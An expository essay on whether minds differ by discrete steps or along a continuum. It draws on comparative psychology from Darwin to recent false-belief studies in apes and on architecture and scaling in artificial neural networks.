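# Do minds differ by discrete steps or along a continuous spectrum?

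## What it means for minds to differ by steps or by degree

Psychologists have argued since the nineteenth century about whether the minds of different species differ in degree or in kind. Charles Darwin held in 1871 that the minds of humans and other animals differ only in degree. Many researchers have agreed with him, while others maintain that some human abilities have no counterpart in any other species. Researchers can now also study the question in artificial neural networks, by enlarging a network and observing which abilities appear.

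On one view, minds fall into step-classes, which are groups of minds whose shared architecture gives them abilities that the minds below them could not gain through any amount of growth. On the continuous view, minds differ in amounts of shared capacities, and any apparent steps result from those amounts. Both sides repeatedly discuss two abilities, theory of mind and symbolic abstraction. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and goals to others and use them to predict behaviour. Symbolic abstraction is reasoning over variables and roles, so that a rule applies to new items.

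The two camps often use the same words for different things, so a paper's vocabulary can mislead readers about which camp it belongs to. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that the biological continuity between humans and other animals hides an equally deep discontinuity between their minds. Yet they describe it as a "discontinuity in the degree" to which animals and humans approximate a system that reasons with symbols. Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, defend a strict continuity theory, which traces human abilities to a greater capacity for storing and passing on information, but they conclude that differences in degree yield differences in kind. *A Formalization of Cognitive Continuity/Discontinuity, to Settle the Darwin's-Mistake Debate* formally defines continuity, a concept researchers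 had until then used informally, and uses that definition to decide in favor of Penn and colleagues. That result doesn't refute someone who calls minds continuous in another sense.

In *Intellect* (reprinted in 2020), the philosopher Mortimer Adler wrote that two things differ in degree when both have some property and one has more of it, and in kind when one has a property that the other lacks. He called a difference in kind superficial if it is caused by a difference in degree, and radical if it rests on something in the constitution of one thing that is absent from the other. Ice, water and steam seem to differ in kind, since people can walk on ice and swim in water, but the difference is superficial because its cause is molecular motion, which varies by degree. Adler believed that humans differ radically from other animals, but he hesitated to give any other example from nature because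 he expected that someone would find a difference of degree underneath it.

Every brain consists of cells and every artificial network of numbers, so any mind can be described in terms of quantities at a low enough level. The idea of a step-class therefore applies at the level of what Barron, Halina and Klein (2023), in *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, call computational architecture: the basic operations, representations, memory and control flow from which a system builds its processes. Control flow means the routes by which information moves through a system and determines what the system does next. In a fruit fly's brain many of these routes form loops, whereas in a nematode worm they run mostly one way, from the senses to the muscles. The test for a step-class is whether a mind could ever cross the gap by growing while its architecture stayed the same.

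### Four claims under one word

Someone who asserts a discontinuity between two minds may be making any of four claims:

- *Behaviour*: one mind does something that the other does not do at all.
- *Mechanism*: the two minds have different architectures.
- *Computation*: one mind can solve a larger class of problems, given inputs of any length.
- *Reach*: evolution, learning or training can later build abilities from one mind that it could not build from the other.

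Behavioural evidence is the easiest kind to collect and to misread. An animal may fail a test because it sees the objects poorly, cannot work the apparatus or does not want the food. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, an editorial on the legacy of the psychologist Euan Macphail, says researchers should rule out perception, motor skill and motivation as explanations before they infer any qualitative or quantitative difference between species. Even a real gap in behaviour may be superficial in Adler's sense, meaning that the same mechanism operates on both sides of it.

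A difference in mechanism can also leave behaviour unchanged. Different architectures are often formally equivalent, meaning that each can compute whatever the other can. In *Explaining Neural Transitions through Resource Constraints*, Klein (2022) argues that complex brains evolve even if simpler ones suffice, because brains compete for scarce resources and a network with loops can use its resources better. Animals on either side of such a change may have similar abilities but very different potential for evolving new ones. In that case, the claims about mechanism and reach are true, but the claim about behaviour is false.

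Computer science has clearer cases in which a machine's mechanism changes but what it can compute does not, or the reverse. A Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Adding a second tape changes its mechanism but not the set of problems it can solve. If its memory is limited, however, adding more can enlarge that set without changing the machine's design. As Cantlon and Piantadosi recount, a machine whose memory stays below log(log *n*), where *n* is the length of the input, can recognise only regular languages, which are sets of strings that a device with a fixed number of internal states can check. "AB repeated any number of times" is a regular language, but "some number of As followed by equally many Bs" is not, because checking it requires a count with no upper limit. With enough extra memory, the machine can recognise that set too.

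Cantlon and Piantadosi take this result as a sign that small gains in memory can bring qualitatively new abilities. But the theorem may not apply directly to animals, because it concerns how memory grows as inputs grow, and an animal's memory does not grow to suit the problem. Strictly speaking, any device with a fixed memory is a finite-state device, and one with ten times the memory can handle longer inputs but belongs to the same class.

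A difference in computational class may never show up in a test. In *Exploring Major Transitions in the Evolution of Biological Cognition*, Voudouris, Barron and colleagues (2025) compared two types of artificial neural network, which is made up of layers of simple units with adjustable connections between them. In a feed-forward network, information passes through the layers once, from input to output. A recurrent network takes its input in sequence and carries an internal state from step to step. The team trained both types to tell grammatical from ungrammatical strings of 12 letters, using 800 strings for training and 200 for testing. The hardest grammar required three runs of equal length, each from its own group of letters, with rules about which letters could correspond. No finite-state device can master such a grammar at every length, but the test used only one length. After adjusting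 for network size and other factors, the team estimated that feed-forward networks classified 92.8% of the test strings correctly, and recurrent networks with gates (a device that stabilises training) 96.5%.

The gap is modest because the strings were short. Three equal runs in a 12-letter string have four letters each, so a network can compare each letter with the one four places later without counting. The recurrent networks did best on this grammar when they received five letters at a time, exactly the width this comparison needs. Cantlon and Piantadosi report the same difficulty with animal experiments on string patterns, where simple heuristics often suffice and the results are hard to interpret.

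The networks also show that a system may be unable to use in practice the computational power it has in principle. Recurrent networks without gates scored below the feed-forward networks on most of the grammars, which Voudouris and colleagues attribute to unstable training. Training can also extend what an animal can learn without changing the kind of brain it has. Chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" later learn about relations between relations more easily than chimpanzees without such training.

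None of the four claims implies that a change happened quickly. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, describes three stages in how early animals coordinated their bodies. At first unspecialised cells did the work collectively, then some cells, such as neurons, took it over, and later those cells formed tissues and organs. The stages differ in structure, yet control passed gradually from one level to the next. Biologists call a structural change a major transition if it alters which later changes evolution can reach, and such a change may take many generations. Voudouris and colleagues also allow for intermediate forms, but add that these tend to be unstable because there are fitness advantages on either side of the gap. A sudden change is also poor evidence of an underlying step, since a kettle comes to the boil at a definite moment although only its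 temperature has been rising.

### Three memory slots and four

Cantlon and Piantadosi give a small example of a gradual change that brings a new ability. Take the sequence ABAB. Someone who holds only AB in mind has nothing to compare the pair with. Someone who holds ABA can't tell whether the pattern is a repetition or a mirror image, because ABA fits both equally well. Someone who holds all four letters can notice that the pair AB occurs twice. So an animal that goes from three memory slots to four can detect the repetition, which gives it a basis for expecting another AB. The increase from three slots to four is no larger than the increase from two to three, but only the later one reveals the repetition. This is a threshold effect, in which a new kind of behaviour appears when a gradually growing quantity passes a certain value.

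They tested the idea with a computer model that searches for the shortest program that produces a given sequence. The model builds its programs from operations such as "pair" and "repeat", so it can describe ABBABBABB as ABB repeated three times. When no program is shorter than the sequence itself, the best the model can do is memorise the sequence. This was generally the case for short sequences, and the model could detect patterns only once it could use more than four or five items.

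The example can support either view. Defenders of the continuous view can say that only a number has changed, so the difference is superficial in Adler's sense. Defenders of steps can say that the animals fall into two groups, one of which will never find the repetition however long it practises. If a step-class requires a gap that growth cannot cross, the example better supports the continuous view, because the animal crossed the gap by growing.

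But the example assumes a lot about the learner's design. In the model, the operations stay the same while memory varies, so the learner with three slots already has "pair" and "repeat" and lacks only the room to use them. A learner that can only record would store ABAB as one more string, even with four slots. A learner with a different routine could manage with three slots by checking each new letter against the letter two places back, since it would hold only the new letter and the two before it. So the threshold depends on the learner's operations and control flow. Cantlon and Piantadosi have a good argument that extra capacity can produce a new ability once the right operations are in place. Much of the dispute is about a separate question, whether apes, crows or small networks have those operations.

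### False beliefs, variables and binding

The standard test for theory of mind is the false-belief task, which checks whether a subject predicts someone's actions from that person's false belief rather than from the facts. In a common version, a child watches a doll put a marble in a basket and leave. While it is away, a second doll moves the marble to a box. The experimenter asks the child where the first doll will look for the marble. A child who answers "in the box" has reported where the marble is. The right answer, "in the basket", requires the child to distinguish what the doll believes from what is true.

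Cantlon and Piantadosi write that children do poorly on theory-of-mind tasks until about the age of five. They also cite a finding that the capacity to handle several relations at once explains 80% of the age-related variance in scores between three and five. This strongly links theory of mind to general capacity. But all the children have human brains, so we cannot tell from this finding whether an ape with the same capacity would pass.

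The basic notions in symbolic abstraction are variables and binding. Someone who has grasped the pattern in ABBA can see it again in CDDC and EFFE, even though the letters differ. The rule is that the outer two items match and so do the inner two. It has the form XYYX, where X and Y are variables, placeholders that any item can fill. Binding is the temporary link between a variable and the item that fills it, so that X stands for C in one sequence and for E in the next. A system that has only stored the letters of ABBA cannot apply them to CDDC.

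Researchers often test animals with relational matching, in which the subject must choose the pair whose items are related in the same way as those in a sample pair. If the sample is two identical circles, the right choice might be two identical squares, and the wrong one a triangle and a star. The squares don't look like the circles, so the subject can't solve the task by matching individual shapes. Cantlon and Piantadosi count four items to keep track of in this task, as in the sequence ABAB, and attribute the failures of apes and young children to limited capacity. Someone who thinks minds differ by steps would say that these subjects lack the ability to bind items to roles, and that more capacity would not supply it.

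### What counts as scaling alone

To decide between these readings, we need cases in which only size changes. The usual measure of a brain's size is its neuron count, the number of nerve cells in the whole brain or in the cortex, its outer layer. For artificial networks, it is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that set the strength of each connection. Training changes the parameters in small steps to lower the training loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and its loss is high when it gives a low probability to the piece that comes next.

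Most large language models are transformers, a network design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. As a transformer processes a text, components called attention heads carry information directly from earlier positions to later ones. For each position, a head weights the earlier positions by relevance and brings in a mixture of their contents. One head might connect a pronoun with the noun it refers to, for example. Each layer contains many heads, and the text passes through the layers in a fixed order.

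Scaling alone means adding parameters, data and training compute, or neurons, while keeping the design and the kind of training fixed. This definition deliberately excludes new architectures, such as a transformer in place of a recurrent network, and new training objectives. For example, if a model first learns to predict text and is then rewarded for solving problems correctly, the kind of training has changed even if the model's size has not.

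Reasoning at run time also falls outside the definition. A model can write out a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that come before its answer. Information moves in one direction within a single pass through the layers, but the text the model writes becomes input to later passes, which gives the whole system a loop and an external memory. This changes the system's control flow without changing its parameters. Tools such as a calculator or a search engine also add operations that the network does not perform itself.

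Several of these things usually change together, so comparing a small early model with a large recent one reveals little about the effect of size. Comparisons between humans and apes have the same weakness. A human adult has more cortical neurons than a chimpanzee, but has also had years of culture in the form of language, teaching and practice with symbols. Even a little such experience can change what an animal can learn, as the chimpanzees with tokens for "same" and "different" show.

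## Darwin, Macphail and Sloman: three early answers, 1871 to 1984

Charles Darwin wrote *The Descent of Man* (1871) to show that humans descend from earlier animals. He expected some readers to accept the evidence from anatomy and still object that the human mind was too different to have the same origin. Darwin agreed that the difference was enormous. But he wrote that if human mental powers had been wholly different in kind from those of other animals, nobody could have been convinced that they had developed gradually. So he tried to show that humans and the higher mammals share their basic faculties.

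Darwin looked for examples of emotion, curiosity, imitation, attention, memory, imagination and reason in animals. He gathered some of the evidence himself. He put a stuffed snake in the monkey house at the Zoological Gardens, and several monkeys panicked. He then put a live snake in a loosely closed paper bag. One monkey opened the bag, looked in and fled, and then the others came up one after another to look. He also tested his dog's memory after five years away, and the dog obeyed him as if he had been gone for half an hour. For much of the rest he relied on other people's stories, such as one about a baboon that mixed mud to throw at an officer it disliked.

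Most of these examples concern emotion and memory, and show little about theory of mind or symbolic abstraction. An exception is a report about tame female elephants that hunters used as decoys. Darwin believed these elephants deceived others on purpose. If he was right, the decoys had some idea of what the other elephants would believe. But a decoy could also learn from its trainers where to stand and what to do, without any such idea.

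Darwin also argued that the mental gap between a lamprey and an ape is much wider than the gap between an ape and a human, yet countless intermediate forms fill it. He pointed as well to children, whose faculties develop a little every day. These comparisons show that a large difference can arise gradually, but not that the same mechanism operates at both ends, because a growing child's brain may be changing in structure as well as in size.

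Part of Darwin's case is no longer accepted. To narrow the gap between apes and Europeans, he placed between them the peoples he called savages, who in his account had few abstract words and no words for numbers above four. But he also recalled that three Fuegians aboard HMS *Beagle*, who had lived in England for some years, mostly resembled the British on the ship in their mental faculties. This counts against his ranking and suggests that he mistook differences in upbringing for differences in mind.

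### What evolution by small changes implies

*A Formalization of Cognitive Continuity/Discontinuity, to Settle the Darwin's-Mistake Debate* distinguishes two of Darwin's claims that readers often conflate. The first is that animal and human minds are continuous. The second is that if they were not, the human mind could not be a product of evolution by natural selection. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli reject the first claim without endorsing the second.

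Evolution by small changes requires each generation to resemble the one before it. Two living species may still differ greatly, because the forms that once connected them are extinct. Small changes can also add up to a new structure, as when fins gradually became legs with digits, so minds could differ by discrete steps even if they evolved gradually.

Darwin accepted that apes lack some human abilities altogether. He imagined apes comparing themselves with humans and admitting that the idea of using definite sounds for definite ideas had never occurred to them. In Adler's terms, lacking an ability altogether is a difference in kind. Darwin nevertheless concluded that the difference was "certainly one of degree and not of kind", which makes sense if he meant that the human ability grew out of something apes already have. He left open whether an ape's mind could acquire language just by getting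 bigger.

Darwin's stories also raised a problem of interpretation, which the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan addressed in 1894. His rule, now known as Morgan's canon, is that nobody should explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental faculty if a lower one would explain it. Morgan's dog could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan had watched it put its head through the railings in various places until it happened to lift the latch, and then repeat what had worked. A visitor who had not seen this might have thought that the dog understood latches.

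Morgan's canon is a rule about evidence, so it can't establish that animals lack the higher faculties. Morgan later added that independent evidence could justify attributing those faculties to animals. Applying the rule unevenly can also make minds appear to differ by a step when they don't. If researchers credit a child with theory of mind for passing a test but explain an ape's success on the same test by learned habits, the difference comes from the researchers' standards. The rule also requires some way of telling higher faculties from lower ones.

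### A tree instead of a ladder

For a long time many psychologists ranked whole species in the same way. In 1969 William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell attacked this practice, which they traced to Aristotle's *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature. One of their targets was M. E. Bitterman, who had compared goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys on two learning tasks. In serial reversal, an animal learns which of two options brings food, and the experimenter switches them each time the animal has learned. In probability learning, both options bring food, but one brings it more often.

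Bitterman found two patterns of performance on each task, which he called ratlike and fishlike. Rats, for example, got faster at learning each new reversal, while goldfish at first seemed not to. Turtles behaved like rats when choosing between places but like fish when choosing between visual cues. Pigeons were ratlike except in visual probability learning. Bitterman concluded that, moving up the scale of species, the new ways of learning appear earlier in spatial problems than in visual ones.

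Hodos and Campbell objected that no such scale exists. Living species are the tips of a branching tree, and none of Bitterman's animals is an ancestor of another, so ranking them can't show how intelligence evolved. The goldfish and rat lineages have been evolving for equally long since they split. Dewey (2007), in an online psychology textbook, describes the mistake as imagining that a slightly smarter rat would think like a cat, and a smart cat like a monkey.

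This is a problem for both the discrete-step view and the single-spectrum view, because both place species along one line and disagree only about whether the line has breaks. Researchers can still rank animals by brain weight or test scores, but different measures may give different rankings. Even the rank of Bitterman's turtles changed with the kind of cue.

However, neither view requires ranking species from lowest to highest. Distantly related animals could belong to the same discrete class of minds if their lineages had independently evolved the same architecture, much as birds and bats both evolved wings. A defender of the continuous view can say that species differ in the amounts of several capacities, with no single order among them.

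Some psychologists also tried to keep a modified ladder. Gary Greenberg, replying to Hodos and Campbell, defended anagenesis, the idea that evolution brings improvement, and treated complexity as a sign of progress. He recommended replacing the old ladder with the "integrative levels" of the psychologist T. C. Schneirla.

In his 1987 article *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, Euan Macphail explained that such levels could reveal the course of evolution only if every lineage had to acquire the same mental devices in the same order, because each device depended on the earlier ones. We could then study the stages in animals from any branch. If lineages had instead reached their abilities by different routes, we could learn little about the ancestors of a more capable species from a less capable one. Anyone who proposes a staircase of minds therefore needs evidence that the order of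 the steps is fixed, as well as evidence of the steps themselves.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

In *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), Macphail reviewed research on fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals. He concluded that nobody had demonstrated a difference in intellect, qualitative or quantitative, between any two non-human vertebrates. He proposed that psychologists adopt the null hypothesis that there are no such differences until someone demonstrated one.

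His main reason was that perception, motor skill and motivation affect test scores too. Researchers can't equalize these simply by treating the animals identically, since the same food pellet may matter more to one species than another. A supposed difference could also easily disappear. Bitterman claimed that goldfish never improve over a series of reversals, but later retracted the claim.

Macphail did describe what would indicate a real difference. If rats and goldfish were equally good at simple associations but only rats improved at reversals, rats would probably have a mechanism that goldfish lacked. If one species was slower only on certain problems, those problems would probably involve a separate mechanism. If it was slower on every problem but could eventually solve them all, that would suggest that both species used the same general mechanisms. The continuous view most naturally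 predicts this last pattern.

He also suggested why vertebrates might have the same intellect despite living so differently. Animals everywhere need to work out which events cause which, and they can do this by forming associations. Natural selection could therefore have favoured the same basic mechanism in fish and monkeys.

Macphail made an exception for humans, attributing their superior intelligence to a device for acquiring language that no other species has. Darwin saw a very wide interval between fish and apes and a narrower one between apes and humans, whereas Macphail saw no demonstrated interval below humans and then a single step. His view is therefore hard to classify as either a spectrum or a series of many steps.

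His critics replied that no experiment could ever refute the null hypothesis. Whenever a species failed a test, someone could suggest a problem with its motivation or perception that the researchers had not ruled out. Bitterman had proposed varying the conditions systematically as a partial remedy. If goldfish perform worse than rats at every level of hunger and with every size of reward, blaming motivation becomes unreasonable. This method can eliminate particular explanations, though never all of them at once.

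The critics have a good point, which limits what we can conclude from Macphail's review. Failing to find a difference is strong evidence of equality only if the tests could have revealed one. A task that every vertebrate can eventually learn may not involve the abilities in which vertebrates differ most. The null hypothesis is a reasonable basis for demanding better experiments, but the evidence does not establish that it describes animal minds correctly.

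Other psychologists questioned whether intelligence was a single ability that could be compared across species. Robert Lockard argued in 1971 that what psychologists called intelligence was a collection of special abilities, each an adaptation to problems in a species' environment. Macphail answered that only experiments could settle this, since two species in different environments might still solve problems in the same way.

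### Sloman's space of possible minds

In "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" (1984), the philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman asked what designs could produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not any animal had evolved them. He rejected a single boundary between things with minds and things without. He also rejected a continuum, because he believed the space of possible minds contains many discontinuities.

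He suggested describing these minds as virtual machines, which are defined by the operations they perform rather than by their physical parts. A chess program, for example, is the same virtual machine on two very different computers. A mind made of neurons and a mind made of software can then be compared directly.

Sloman based his argument for discontinuities on how programs change. A programmer can make a chess program faster by any amount, but adding a routine for consulting past games is a discrete change, because the program either has the routine or doesn't. In *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?*, Sloman (1996) gave faster processing as an example of smooth change and the move from a reactive system to a deliberative one as an example of a discontinuity. A reactive system responds as soon as something triggers it, while a deliberative system represents several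 possible actions and compares them before it acts.

Another of his examples is symbolic abstraction. Propositional logic treats "Ann is taller than Bob" as a single unit. Predicate logic separates the relation from the people, so it can express a rule for any *x* and *y*: if *x* is taller than *y*, then *y* is not taller than *x*. Storing more propositional sentences would never supply the variables needed for that rule.

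Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, described a comparable addition for theory of mind. Suppose someone believes there are fairies in his garden and wants to keep them happy. To understand him, another person must represent his belief without acting as if there were fairies. One solution is an architecture that can keep such information separate and block its normal uses. This architecture would also help in a false-belief task. Sloman left the question of which animals have it to further research.

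He also recommended describing the strengths and weaknesses of each design instead of ranking designs by a single number. Hodos and Campbell had the same view, although their reasons came from evolution and his came from engineering.

The argument about half a mechanism works for a program's instructions, but it is weaker for behaviour, because a new routine may run so rarely that nobody notices it. It is weaker still for neural networks. Partway through training, a group of units may carry out an operation correctly on some inputs and wrongly on others, which is reasonably close to half a mechanism. Sloman noted that a set of rules drawing on several memories can have some features of a neural network, which blurs the boundary between the two.

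The argument also yields too many discontinuities. Every added instruction is a small break, and millions of small breaks are hard to distinguish from continuous change. To divide minds into a few distinct classes, one has to show that certain additions matter far more than others. Some plausibly do, such as recursion. A programmer can handle nested phrases by writing a longer routine for each extra level of nesting, or by writing a recursive routine, which calls itself. The two programs may do equally well on short phrases, but only the recursive one can handle every depth that memory allows without new instructions.

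An individual may also be able to cross a discontinuity between two designs. Sloman thought that learning could change a mind's architecture, and pointed out that a tadpole becomes a frog and an infant may become a physicist. He also distinguished several levels of architecture within one system, from the physical machine up to the large-scale organisation of its abilities. A neural network can therefore develop a new routine at a higher level during training while its layers and connections stay the same. Whether it has crossed a step depends on which level has to stay fixed for it to count as the same design.

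## The case for one large step between animals and humans, 1978 to 2026

The phrase "theory of mind" comes from a 1978 paper by the psychologists Premack and Woodruff, *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* They showed an adult chimpanzee called Sarah videotapes of a human actor with a problem. In some, he could not reach bananas or get out of a locked cage. In others, he shivered beside a broken heater or tried to play an unplugged phonograph. After each tape, Sarah received several photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as a stick, a key or a lit wick. She consistently chose the right one. Premack and Woodruff argued that her choices make sense if she recognised the problem and understood what the actor was trying to do.

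Sarah may simply have known that keys go with locks. Even if she understood the actor's purpose, the experiment does not show whether she understood beliefs, because nobody on the tapes held a false belief. The false-belief task, which psychologists developed a few years later, is harder to pass just by knowing which objects go together. Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, reviewed two decades of research and concluded that it had made no substantial progress. Call and Tomasello (2008) were more positive, finding solid evidence that chimpanzees understand what others want, see and know, but no evidence that chimpanzees understand false beliefs.

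The argument about symbolic abstraction took its modern form in 1988, when the cognitive scientists Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two kinds of model in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. Connectionist models are artificial neural networks, while classical models build thoughts out of symbols, much as a language builds sentences out of words. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". A classical model explains this easily because the two thoughts have the same parts and differ only in who fills which role. A network could learn either thought without the other, so if it understands both, that is an accident of its training.

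Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) believed that animals think systematically too. If they were right, humans and other animals share a symbolic architecture, and any step must separate both from simpler minds. Critics replied that neural networks could reproduce many of the examples of systematic thought without classical symbols, and that nobody had defined systematicity well enough to test it. Twenty years later, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli objected that the experiments on animals did not support the claim that animals think systematically.

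### A symbol system as the yardstick

*Darwin's mistake* compares minds with a physical symbol system, an idea from the computer scientist Allen Newell. Such a system stores discrete symbols, combines them into structures, and applies rules that depend on the structure and not on what the symbols stand for. From "*a* is taller than *b*" and "*b* is taller than *c*" it can infer that *a* is taller than *c*, and it can use the same rule for "older than" or any other transitive relation.

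Penn and colleagues don't think any brain works exactly like this, but they think human thought comes close and animal thought much less so. They compare the two feature by feature, and credit animals with a good deal. Scrub-jays remember where and when they stored many pieces of food, and can update one of these memories without disturbing the others, so the memories must be discrete. An animal that can represent A dominating B can probably also represent B dominating A, so its thoughts must have parts that it can recombine.

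Penn and colleagues argue that animals don't distinguish between a role and whatever fills it. People can think about lovers or tools in general, although neither group has a common appearance. On this account, animals sort things by features they can perceive. A baboon might treat two females as related because they spend a lot of time together. But Penn and colleagues see no evidence that any animal understands how "grandmother of" relates to "mother of", or what "mother of" and "father of" have in common. Their relational reinterpretation hypothesis holds that many animals perceive relations between things, but only humans reinterpret those relations as structures of roles, which they can compare with one another.

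This claim is about mechanism as well as behaviour, and it explains why an animal might seem systematic without being so in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense. A monkey can imagine either of two rivals winning a fight because both look like possible winners, and it needs no general notion of a winner.

### Sameness as an amount of variety

Relational matching seems to test this hypothesis directly, since the subject has to match the relation between the items, not the items themselves. By 2008 chimpanzees, orangutans and a gorilla had passed it with pairs of items, and baboons and pigeons had passed it with larger arrays. Penn and colleagues argue that none of these animals needed to understand sameness, because they could have judged how much variety the sample contained and chosen the display with a similar amount.

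A common measure of variety is entropy. If *p*ᵢ is the share of items of kind *i*, the entropy of a display is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ.

In 2001 Joël Fagot and colleagues trained two baboons and two people on arrays of 16 icons and then cut the arrays to two icons. The people did about as well as before. The baboons still did well when the two icons were the same, but they fell to chance when the icons were different. An animal that responds to variety, measured here as entropy, should make this mistake. Sixteen identical icons have an entropy of 0, and sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4. With two icons the values are only 0 and 1, so the difference should be harder to notice, and an entropy of 1 is closer to 0 than to 4.

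Another experiment suggests that what animals learn about sameness in one task may not carry over to the next. Baboons had already learned to sort pairs of objects by whether they looked the same, and single objects by whether they were food. They then had to judge whether two objects belonged to the same category, and needed an average of 14,576 more trials to reach 80% correct on new pairs.

Sarah seemed to do better. In 1981 her trainers reported that she could complete analogies, some with geometric figures and others with household objects, such as a padlock and key paired with a tin can and can opener. A later study with figures showed that she was counting the features that differed within each pair, so she treated a change of colour and shape as equivalent to a change of size and filling. Nobody has repeated her success with household objects, and Penn and colleagues consider it weak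 evidence by itself.

In a published reply, Roger Thompson and Timothy Flemming pointed out a weakness in the entropy account. Rhesus monkeys had learned to judge pairs as same or different without the lopsided errors that the baboons made, but the same monkeys failed relational matching over thousands of trials. If both tasks required only an estimate of variety, monkeys that had learned the first should have been able to learn the second. Penn and colleagues answered that relational matching may be computationally harder for primates. That is possible, but then the entropy account no longer predicts which animals will pass.

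Thompson and Flemming drew the line between apes and monkeys instead, because the apes that passed had usually learned symbols first. In one experiment with five chimpanzees, the four with earlier symbol training passed and the fifth did not. Thompson's later work weakened this proposal. In 2011 he and Fagot gave 29 baboons free access to computers that presented a relational matching task with pairs of shapes. Six learned the task after many thousands of trials and applied it to new shapes, although none had symbol training.

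Wasserman (2008), in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds*, suggested that animals may fail such tests because they lack the experiences that prepare a child for them. A newborn shows no more sign of reasoning about relations than a newly hatched pigeon. We don't yet know which experiences lead the child to such reasoning, so we can't be sure that a pigeon with similar experiences would fail. The children's results partly support him. Three-year-olds choose at random in relational matching but do much better if an experimenter gives the matching pairs a name.

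In 2015 Wasserman and a group led by Anna Smirnova in Moscow reported training two hooded crows to match cards that were identical in colour, shape or number of items. They then gave the birds relational problems. If the sample card showed two circles of the same size, for example, the correct choice was two squares of the same size, not two circles of different sizes. Both crows chose correctly well above chance without any training in relational matching.

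The crows' success makes it hard to claim that relational matching requires a primate brain or training with symbols. But two birds are a very small sample, and the entropy explanation also applies to them, because two equal sizes contain less variety than two unequal ones. So some animals can now do this task as humans do, but their success can't show whether they represent roles.

Penn and colleagues proposed a better test for dolphins that imitate a trainer. The trainer puts a ball in a basket. The dolphin has a small basket, a larger box, and a ball too large for either, so it can copy the action only by putting the basket in the box. This requires giving the basket the role that the trainer's ball had, rather than matching objects by appearance. If a dolphin solved many such problems, each with different objects, its success would be hard to explain by an estimate of variety.

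### Rules, models and hidden causes

In 2008 the strongest evidence that animals could learn abstract rules came from tamarin monkeys. After hearing sequences of syllables with the pattern AAB or ABB, the monkeys seemed to notice when new syllables broke the pattern. Penn and colleagues accepted the result but argued that the monkeys needed to hear only which sounds repeated. A rule such as noun-verb-noun is different, because two nouns need not sound alike. The journal *Cognition* retracted the tamarin study in 2010, after an internal examination at Harvard University found that the data did not support the published findings.

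Valerie Kuhlmeier and colleagues also tested whether chimpanzees could use a scale model as a map. Seven chimpanzees watched someone hide a miniature can of soda in a model one-seventh the size of a room or enclosure, then looked for a real can in the full-sized space. Six of the seven did better than chance when each hiding place looked like its miniature version. When all the hiding places looked alike and only their positions differed, two succeeded. Even these two may not have understood the map. The four positions never changed, so the animals could have memorised which place in the model went with which place in the full-sized space.

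The best-known test of whether animals understand causes is the trap tube. An animal uses a stick to push food out of a transparent tube, and loses the food if it falls through a hole in the middle into a cup below. One of four capuchin monkeys learned, after about 90 trials, to push the food away from the hole. When the experimenters turned the tube over, so that the hole was on top and harmless, the monkey still avoided it. Three of seven chimpanzees eventually solved the original task, and they also kept avoiding the hole when the tube was inverted. Penn and colleagues conclude that these animals learned what to avoid without understanding why.

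The inverted tube is a doubtful test of that, because the animal loses nothing by avoiding a harmless hole. In 2005 Francisco Silva and colleagues found that adult humans also tend to push the food away from it. Rooks provide better evidence. Seven of eight rooks learned to pull food away from a working trap when the apparatus also contained a harmless one. Only one of the seven then solved versions that lacked the visual cues they had learned, and none of seven other rooks did so in a follow-up. These failures are informative because those versions required the birds to give up a familiar cue.

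### False beliefs after 2008

Experiments on theory of mind face a similar problem. Scrub-jays that hide food in front of a rival often move it later, when they are alone. If a bird that watched them is present when they recover the food, they tend to move food from the tray that bird saw. They seem to know what the rival knows. Penn and colleagues reply that a jay could follow a rule such as "move food that a competitor has faced", and that crediting the jay with an understanding of knowledge explains nothing more about its behaviour.

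They did describe an experiment, adapted from an idea of Cecilia Heyes's, that would be harder to explain with such rules. A jay learns from its own experience that it can see through one barrier but not through another. To a bird on the far side, the two barriers look equally opaque. The experimenters then test whether the jay hides its food from a new rival behind the barrier that really blocks the view. The rival's behaviour would give it no clue, so the jay would have to apply its own experience to another bird.

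In 2016, Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues reported the first signs that apes understand false beliefs. They recorded the eye movements of chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans watching short films. In one film, a man sees someone in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. While he is away fetching a stick, the costumed figure moves to the other haystack and then runs off. Of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack when the man returned, 20 looked first at the one where he wrongly believed the figure was hiding. In a second film, with a stolen stone and two boxes, 17 of 22 apes looked first at the box that matched the false belief.

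The first result on its own could be luck, since 30 coin tosses give a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. The second is less likely to be luck. The hidden figure or stone was gone by the time the man returned, so the apes weren't just looking at where it was. They showed no such preference in a control film with moving shapes in place of people, which counts against the idea that the movements alone directed their eyes. But an ape could still have passed by expecting people to search where they last saw something.

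In 2019 the same group addressed this possibility with a test very similar to the one proposed for scrub-jays. Some apes handled a barrier that they could see through up close, while others handled one that looked the same from a distance but was opaque. All the apes then watched the same film, in which a man goes behind such a barrier while someone moves an object and takes it away. Only the apes that had handled the opaque barrier expected him to look in the wrong place. The others, Discover Wildlife reported, expected him to act as though he had seen through it. A rule about the man's behaviour can't explain this difference, because both groups saw him behave in the same way.

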